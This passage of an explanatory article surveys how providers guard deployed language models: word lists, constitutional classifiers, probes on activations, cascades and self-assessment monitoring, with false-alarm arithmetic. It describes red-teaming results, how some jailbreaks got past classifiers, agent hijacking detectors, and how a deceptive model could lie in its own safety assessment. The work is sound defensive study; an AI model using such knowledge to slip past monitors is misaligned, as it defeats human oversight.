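# Activation-based controls and prompt filtering as safeguards in deployed AI models

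## At what points can a provider restrict what a model produces?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Providers, the companies that run these models for the public, keep them on their own servers and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. A model that can explain a chemistry exercise or fix a bug may also be able to help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a network. Providers therefore add safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

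The oldest safeguard is to train the model to refuse. Training alone is not enough, because users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally decline. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training techniques too fragile to rely on. Most providers of powerful models now add controls around the model or inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, separates safeguards that developers build into the model's parameters from external ones that act while the model runs.

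### One request, five points of control

When a user types a question and attaches a file, software combines them with the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier conversation, then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the model computes anything, the provider can run an *input filter*. This is either a fixed rule or a text classifier, a separate model that scores how likely text is to break a rule. Anthropic's current help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that the company's checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

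The tokens then pass through the model's layers, a series of processing steps. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token. These lists, called activations, encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. Kimi K3 shows how many numbers this can involve. Moonshot AI released this open-weight model, which anyone can download, in July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The specification sheet in APXML's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and 7,168 numbers per token at each layer, which comes to roughly 667,000 numbers per token and 667 million for a thousand-token prompt.

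A provider can use a model's activations to restrict its output in two ways. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them, so it doesn't affect the answer unless it raises an alarm. In *steering*, software adjusts the activations partway through the computation, and the remaining layers compute from the adjusted values, which may well change the answer.

The model computes the next token from the activations at its last layer, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An *output classifier* can therefore score the answer while the model is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one that scores the answer at every token and cuts it off once the score passes a limit. A variant, the exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the prompt, which helps when the answer looks harmless on its own.

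A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model serves users. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token. A *weight-level change*, such as training a model to refuse, is a lasting alteration to these numbers by further training or direct editing. The change takes effect before any request arrives and applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model.

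Providers have other controls, such as deciding who gets an account or which tools a model may use. These restrict the user or the model's environment more than the text it produces.

### Detecting and altering

Input filters, probes and output classifiers only produce a score, which has no effect until the provider attaches an action to it. Steering and weight-level changes act directly on the model's behaviour, without first classifying the request. Detectors therefore make errors on particular exchanges, which someone with the logs can count, whereas altering the model may make many answers slightly worse without any record of which ones.

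Published classifications often divide these controls differently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into model-level measures (filtering training data, further training), deployment-level measures (monitoring, access control) and pre-release evaluations. Steering fits this scheme poorly because it happens during deployment, like monitoring, but changes the model's behaviour, like training. The term "steering" can also mislead. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), "response steering" means adding instructions to the system prompt after a classifier flags something. This changes the model's activations only indirectly, whereas interpretability researchers use "steering" to mean editing them directly.

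When a safeguard flags an exchange, the provider can respond in several ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists blocking or modifying the response, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in extreme cases, going to law enforcement. A provider can also log the exchange and look for patterns later. A more recent option, fallback, hands the flagged request to a less capable model. On the Fable models, Anthropic does this with many biology and offensive-security requests and shows the user a notice, but it blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. How much a mistaken flag affects the user depends on the action. The user gets a weaker answer under fallback, gets no answer under a block, and notices nothing under logging.

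Providers usually use more than one control. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitoring activations alongside independent input and output filters, because obfuscated or indirect wording often gets past filters that check only the text.

### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

A detector typically gives each exchange a score between 0 and 1, and the provider acts on those that score above a threshold it chooses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags. False negatives are harmful exchanges that score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector.

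Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign, a "safety margin" that makes harmful requests less likely to slip through. After outside researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. In biology, by contrast, it later reduced how often its safeguards triggered: Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate detection and how much from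 looser criteria.

Average miss rates also make a detector look better than it is, because attackers search for the requests it misses. If a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and the more serious problem is that a wording that works once will often work again.

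The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps and novices cannot check the answers, so a method that works at every step is far more useful to them than a single leaked answer. Anthropic therefore ranks narrower jailbreaks lower. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, and a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.

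### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Because harmful requests are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can block mostly harmless exchanges. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones would block 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones each day, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct.

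The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, the harmless traffic dominates the bottom of the fraction. Changing one assumption at a time shows which numbers matter.

| Change to the example | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Correct blocks |
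|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Detector catches every harmful exchange | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.005% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, not 100 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |

When misuse is rare, catching all of it barely helps unless false alarms are also very rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. If intrusions caused 2 in every 100,000 log records, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that if a much smaller share were real, the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarm.

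The 0.05% in the example is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate for its final system in a month-long trial on live traffic. The paper's figure is the share of all queries flagged, rather than the share of harmless ones, but the two are nearly equal when harm is this rare. The 100 harmful exchanges are an assumption, and a service with far more abuse would have a better ratio.

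A detector can score well on standard tests and still give mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to notice when planted instructions have taken over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. One detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

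A detector's false-positive rate also varies with the type of traffic. When Kramár and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier for cyberattack requests, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless questions about security. In practice, the 5,000 mistaken blocks in the example would fall repeatedly on biologists and security engineers, and Anthropic advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research for now. If the mistaken blocks were spread at random, someone who sends 20 messages a day would lose about one answer every hundred days, which many people would accept if the 95 correct blocks kept help from would-be weapon makers.

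Because of this arithmetic, engineers tend to decide first how many false alarms the service can tolerate, and then see how much harm a detector can catch within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues tuned most of the classifiers in their comparison so that they refused 0.1% of conversations in a public chat dataset, then measured how well the classifiers stopped attacks. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when they chose a threshold.

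The rarity of harmful exchanges also explains the cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because its alarms trigger a second check rather than a refusal. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

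### Robustness, cost and auditability

Three tests allow a comparison between controls as unlike as a prompt filter and an edit to the weights.

Robustness is the effort a determined attacker needs to get harmful help despite the control. The best evidence comes from red-teaming, in which a provider pays or invites people to defeat a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues count serious breaches per thousand attempts, and report one breach in about 198,000 attempts on their final system. Such a figure means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything can't be breached. Sharma and colleagues put a prototype through more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but it refused far more than their later versions.

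Safeguards can require more computing power, delay responses and make a model less useful. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double costs. The later classifiers of Sharma and colleagues increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Steering and weight-level changes can damage answers that were already acceptable.

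Auditability is how far someone other than the operator can check what a safeguard did and why. There is less evidence on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that no standardised external audits exist of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor would also learn little from counts of blocked requests, because few of the blocks in the worked example were correct. Users can see that a safeguard acted when a fallback comes with a notice, and auditors can examine logged scores, but an answer from a steered or retrained model can look like any other answer.

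## How do input filters and output classifiers work?

Input filters and output classifiers work on text, so a provider can add them to a finished model without accessing its weights or activations. The simplest search for words on a list, while the most elaborate are large language models that check a conversation against written rules. These models capture more of the text's meaning but usually cost more to run.

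### Word lists and moderation models

A word-list filter searches the prompt for forbidden terms and blocks the request if it finds one. It needs no machine learning and almost no computing power, and anyone who has the list can work out in advance what it will block. But a single word is weak evidence of what a person wants. A list that contains "ricin" blocks a nurse's question about how to treat ricin poisoning and lets through a dangerous request that never names the poison.

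Lists work better for finding copies of known material. Anthropic checks images that users upload to its own products against databases of known child sexual abuse material. The software compares hashes, short strings computed from each file, so the check requires no judgement about what an image shows. The check can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued.

A moderation model is a text classifier for broad kinds of unwanted content, such as hate, violence or sexual material. Developers train it on passages that people have labelled, and it learns to predict the label from the whole passage. It usually gives each category a separate score, so a provider can be strict about one and lenient about another. Sharma and colleagues credit Markov and colleagues (2023) with identifying the importance of data quality and of active learning, in which developers pick the examples that people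 should label next. Moderation models can also help filter training data before a new model is trained. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using the company's moderation model and other classifiers to keep harmful material out of training data.

Weapons questions are harder for a general moderation model to classify. A request for help purifying a restricted chemical can read like ordinary laboratory writing, with nothing hateful or violent in it, and few real examples are available for training.

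### How Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic published a method for overcoming the shortage of examples by having language models write them. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution" of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics included acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while permitted ones included common medications and high-school chemistry. The researchers found the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals, presumably because a classifier that sees only forbidden examples can learn to flag chemistry in general.

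The team then turned the rules into training data. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse, wrote questions across all the categories and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out cases where the first had refused. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also prompted a model to invent new attacks, some spread over several turns. Contractors supplied harmless queries so that the classifiers would also learn what ordinary use looks like.

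The system is quick to update because the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules in the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. Outsiders could also read these rules, although they would learn only what the classifier should do.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's entire input inside a template describing the task. It classifies the input by predicting the next token. This is comparatively simple because the input is already complete when the classifier runs.

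The output classifier has to act while the answer is still incomplete. It too is a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at each token into a score. (This layer reads the classifier's own activations, whereas a probe reads those of the model writing the answer.) The score estimates, from the part written so far, whether the full answer will be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens with a label $y$, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, training minimises

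$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\,p_k)$$

$p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens. Binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, is large when an estimate is confidently wrong. Summing it over every position trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. The team also kept the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, with weight $\lambda$, to stabilise training.

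In live use, one score above the threshold ends the answer for good, so the highest score so far is the one that matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the first four scores would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. The answer stops at the third token, and the lower score at the fourth comes too late to make a difference. Training on the running maximum matches this use, but each example then corrects only the position with the highest score, which can make training unstable. The team therefore blended the raw score $s_k$ with the running maximum:

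$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j$$

The weight $\omega$ rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier learned from every position early on, and by the end it was being trained on the decision it would make in production.

### What the tests found

Anthropic tested two main versions, and their results are easy to confuse. The prototype went through the large red-teaming exercise, while the low refusal and computing figures come from a later version.

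| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | 183 active red-teamers, more than 3,000 hours | Automated attacks |
| Main result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
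| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | Higher than the later version's | 23.7% |

Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions, and they could earn up to $15,000. The team estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

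None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to count as a success. When an answer needed detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six across all their reports.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software. After the output classifier correctly flagged the answer, the software still sent users up to 128 more tokens that it should have withheld.

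The researchers also estimated how much the red-teaming result would help an attacker in practice. Based on the best participant's results, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The researchers call this model illustrative, and its weakest assumption is probably independence, since an approach that works on one question may well work on the next.

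The team replayed a 10% sample of the red-teamers' queries against different configurations to measure how much each component reduced successful attacks. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and 14% on one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction came from checking the prompt. The first two rates are probably low because participants had reworded many questions until they were no longer asking for quite the same thing.

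The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The team then applied improved methods to the same broad set of weapons rules, and false positives fell to about 1.74% of traffic. Attack success on the replayed queries also fell, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved system.

The widely quoted figures come from the chemical-weapons version. In Anthropic's announcement, Sharma and colleagues describe a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, in which the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The accompanying paper reports the same improvement on 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training. In both accounts, the 86% starting point reflects the team's decision to discard attacks that failed even against a helpful-only model, which left unusually effective ones.

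The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations and was not statistically significant. But the figure is an average over all kinds of users, and the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get eight chemical-weapons questions past a system guarded against them. Sharma and colleagues count 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimate that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used something close to it.

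The demo was easier to beat than a real service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, but in production it could retrain them and investigate users who kept triggering them. Still, a motivated person found one method that worked throughout, despite the low average success rate of attacks in automated tests.

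### Harm that appears only when both sides are read

The first Constitutional Classifiers used an input classifier that checked only the prompt and an output classifier that checked only the answer. Checking them separately can miss harm that appears only when the two are read together. For example, "Double the quantity and leave it overnight" is good advice about bread dough but could be dangerous in reply to a different question. Similarly, a prompt may be ambiguous until the model has answered it.

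Sharma and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by training the input classifier to block prompts that set up an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. If it catches all of those, the output classifier only has to classify answers that make sense alone. But if the input classifier misses one, the output classifier may not recognize the answer as harmful, and some of the most successful strategies in the public demo worked by getting past the output classifier. Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead uses an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer.

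### General models as judges

A provider can also skip the special training and use a capable general model to judge text. The provider writes a prompt containing the rules and the text, and the model outputs a decision or a score. To change the rules, the provider edits the prompt.

The provider still has to decide what the judge reads and what question it answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes several versions of the judge's prompt. One supplies a single message from the assistant, and others supply the whole conversation up to that point. Another pair differs in the question, with the first version asking about the intention behind a series of tasks and the second about the assistant's latest action. These questions can have different correct answers when a user asks for something malicious and the model declines, because the request is malicious but the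 assistant's action is harmless.

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three classifiers made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompted classifier had only instructions, another reasoned before deciding, and the third had 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers ran on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they stopped more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals than any of the three. They also used less computing power.

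That comparison may not hold for stronger judges. The same researchers trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a forum post, argues that misuse detection is a capability, so more powerful models should catch subtler cases. Its evidence includes relatively good results from a basic prompt. The post also notes that outsiders had no access to the leading companies' own monitoring systems, which limits how far its results apply to those systems. By October 2026, Anthropic was measuring one of its cheaper detectors against a strong prompted classifier.

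### The cascade, and OpenAI's biology monitor

A strong judge model takes a lot of compute if it has to read everything, so OpenAI's biology safeguards use a cascade in which a lighter detector screens traffic first and the judge reads what it flags. OpenAI deployed the judge before the detector. In April 2025, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that the company had added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models. By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was running a two-tier system on all traffic to the thinking versions of that model.

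The first tier is a fast classifier that detects only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the system passes it to the second tier, a reasoning model that places the response in a taxonomy of biological threats. One category covers assistance with weaponisation that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. Another covers high-risk dual-use work, such as detailed help with modifying a self-replicating biological agent, which could serve vaccine research or an attack. A third covers general scientific explanation. The category determines whether the user may see the response. In each turn, OpenAI ran these checks on the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

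The two tiers multiply each other's errors. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches. If the first tier has recall $r_1$, and the second catches a share $r_2$ of the harmful cases that reach it, the recall of the whole system is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

If, for example, the first tier flags 98% of harmful cases and the judge catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88% overall. Harmful cases that the first tier misses never reach the judge, so the total can't exceed 98% even with a perfect judge. Reporting the judge's catch rate alone would therefore overstate the system's performance.

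The two tiers' false positive rates also multiply, so fewer harmless exchanges are blocked. If the first tier passes on 5% of harmless traffic and the judge wrongly blocks 1% of what it receives, 0.05% of harmless traffic is blocked. The system also needs less computing power because the judge reads only what the first tier passes on. If the judge uses as much computing power per exchange as the main model, reading 5% of the traffic adds about 5% to the total, plus what the first tier uses.

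These averages mostly reflect people who rarely mention biology. Nearly all of a working biologist's messages go to the judge, so the biologist faces close to the judge's full 1% error rate, about twenty times the average.

The design dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's overall safety approach as similar to that for earlier models in the series. Biology filtering also remained separable from the model. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the programming interface's biological content filter turned off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge, which gives some idea of the capabilities the filter is meant to restrict.

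### Self-assessment after the answer

Some detectors flag content without blocking it. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 lists offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring alongside blocking safeguards. Monitoring can use slower or less precise methods because a mistaken flag doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

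In October 2026, Anthropic announced a form of monitoring in which the model that held the conversation also rates it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. After each response from Claude, software appends a short instruction to produce a safety assessment. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

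Self-assessment takes little extra compute because it reuses results the model has already computed. To write each new token, a language model needs intermediate results for all the earlier ones, which the server stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache already covers the conversation, so the assessment requires computation only for a short instruction and a few output tokens. A separate classifier can't use that cache, because its weights are different and would produce different intermediate results. It has to process the whole conversation itself, often along with a long set of rules. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, self-assessment might process 100 more, while a separate classifier would process at least 20,000, though perhaps on a smaller model that uses less compute per token.

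*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computing at less than 2% on production traffic. It also reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting, accurate flags and categories, and priority scores close to the stronger model's. The instruction can be so short because Claude learned the rules during this training.

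In an Anthropic study, Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they do not reflect any kind of misuse that both methods miss.

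A 1% false-positive rate would also be far too high for blocking. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, it would produce about 100,000 false flags and 78 correct ones. Much of what Anthropic looks for, such as fraud, is probably more common than that, but reviewers would still need a way to sort the flags. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. Repeated flags help distinguish persistent misuse from scattered mistakes. The system once traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer, and Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

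Self-assessment also seems to improve with model size. 凤凰网 describes a test of four model sizes in which recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic left examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. This suggests that the model draws on a general understanding of harm, which helps it spot kinds of misuse that nobody has written a rule for.

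The method raises a flag only after the user has the answer, which limits what it can prevent. This delay is acceptable for catching a fraud operation that runs for weeks, but much less so if a single answer contains the missing step for making a weapon.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, since an attacker who sees a block can adjust the wording and try again. Hidden flags don't give attackers that feedback. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a separate moderation model is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate, whereas in self-assessment the same weights must recognise that they have just been misled. O'Shei expects providers to keep independent controls alongside it. Either explanation fits the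 54% figure. Hiding the flags solves the feedback problem, but it doesn't help if the model still accepts the attacker's framing when it writes the assessment. This dependence would matter more if a model were deliberately deceptive, because it could lie in its assessment as easily as in its answer.

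## How does a probe detect misuse from a model's activations?

A probe applies a formula to the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to write out a verdict as it does in self-assessment. The formula is small enough to run at every token.

### Training a probe

Training starts with exchanges that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs each one through the model that the probe will guard and collects the activations, leaving the model's own weights fixed. For a token with activations $\mathbf{x}$, a linear probe computes

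$$z = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{x}$, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the raw score $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5.

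Suppose a toy model has three activations per token. With $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, a token with activations $(1.5, 0.5, 2)$ gets a raw score of $3 - 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 2.5$, or a probability of about 0.92. If the label $y$ is 0, for harmless, the probe is badly wrong, and training changes the weights in proportion to $(y-p)\,\mathbf{x}$. All three weights fall, and the third falls most because its activation is the largest. After many such corrections, $\mathbf{w}$ points in a direction that separates the two groups as well as a weighted sum can.

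Training a probe takes fairly little data. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples, only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained a toxicity probe on the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 1,400 internet comments. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent collecting activations. The probe assigned a 0.025 probability of toxicity to a thank-you for a recipe and 0.991 to an insult.

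The developer also has to choose which layers to use. Kramár and colleagues at Google used one layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, which worked better in Anthropic's tests than using fewer layers. During training, the Google team could save one layer's activations to disk and reuse them for each new probe design, whereas Anthropic found it faster to recompute the activations from all layers than to move that much data in and out of storage.

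### Why a linear rule can work

A probe can detect a disguised request for malware with only a weighted sum because the complex processing needed to interpret the text has already happened in the model's layers. The probe only has to pick out one result of that processing.

Whether a weighted sum can do that depends on how the model stores what it has extracted. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the idea by treating an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of concept vectors, $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{c}_1 + \dots + \mathbf{c}_n$. A probe's dot product then splits into separate terms:

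$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_1 + \dots + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_n$$

If $\mathbf{w}$ points along the vector for "request for an attack tool" and is nearly perpendicular to the others, the other terms almost vanish and the score depends almost entirely on that concept. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

One reason to expect models to store information this way is that they also use dot products to choose the next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of each candidate token depends on the dot product of the context's vector with a vector for that token. Training therefore favors vectors from which dot products can extract information, at least at the last layer. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also describes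 experiments in which a simple linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across different topics.

None of this guarantees that harmfulness has a direction of its own. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims about a concept's direction only make sense for a particular model, location within it, definition of the concept and dataset. A company's policy defines "cyber misuse", for example, and that category may not match anything the model represents as a unit. Some developers therefore add a small nonlinear step. In most of their more elaborate probes, Kramár and colleagues pass the activations through a two-layer network, 100 units wide, before computing a score.

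### From token scores to one decision

A prompt with 5,000 tokens produces 5,000 scores, which the provider must combine into one decision. The simplest method is to take their mean, which simplifies training because each exchange reduces to a single average vector. Averaging fails when the harmful part is short. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 4 and the rest score −3, the mean is −2.99, barely different from a harmless prompt's. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a mean probe missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

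Taking the highest token score avoids this, but then a single odd token can block a harmless exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average as a compromise. At each token, the new average is halfway between the token's score and the previous average:

$$m_t = 0.5\,z_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

The probe's final score is the highest value the average reaches. Suppose the threshold is 2 and five tokens score −3, −2, 4, 3 and 3. The averages are −1.5, −1.75, 1.13, 2.06 and 2.53, so the probe raises an alarm at the fourth token. If the high score is an isolated spike, as in −3, −2, 4, −3 and −3, the average peaks at 1.13, below the threshold, then falls to −0.94 and −1.97, so the probe raises no alarm. Of the three methods, only the moving average gets both cases right.

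| Method | Sustained high scores | Isolated spike | Result with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −1.4 | Misses the sustained case |
| Highest token | 4 | 4 | Flags both |
| Highest moving average | 2.53 | 1.13 | Flags only the sustained case |

The average depends mostly on the last few tokens. The current token has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and a token ten places back less than a thousandth. A single token with a high enough score can still push the average over the threshold. In the example, the third token would need a score above 5.75. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues limited this risk by converting each score to a probability before averaging, so that no token could add more than 0.5. Kramár and colleagues describe the same method with raw scores, which have no upper limit.

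The model can also combine the evidence itself. For a "suffix probe", Cunningham, Peng and colleagues followed the prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information, then scored only the activations at the last token. This resembles asking the model to assess the prompt, except that the model doesn't write an answer. The suffix probe performed about as well as the moving average in their tests, but it needs more computing because the model must process the extra text.

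### Designs for very long inputs

Some models accept prompts of a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. A moving average of the probe's scores could then cross the threshold by accident at any of a million tokens. Training on long prompts helps, but it cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for ways of combining scores that a developer could train on short prompts and use on long ones.

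Their starting point was the attention probe, which other researchers had developed. It weights tokens by how relevant they appear, whereas the mean treats them all alike. If $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the processed activation vector at token $j$, one "head" of the probe computes

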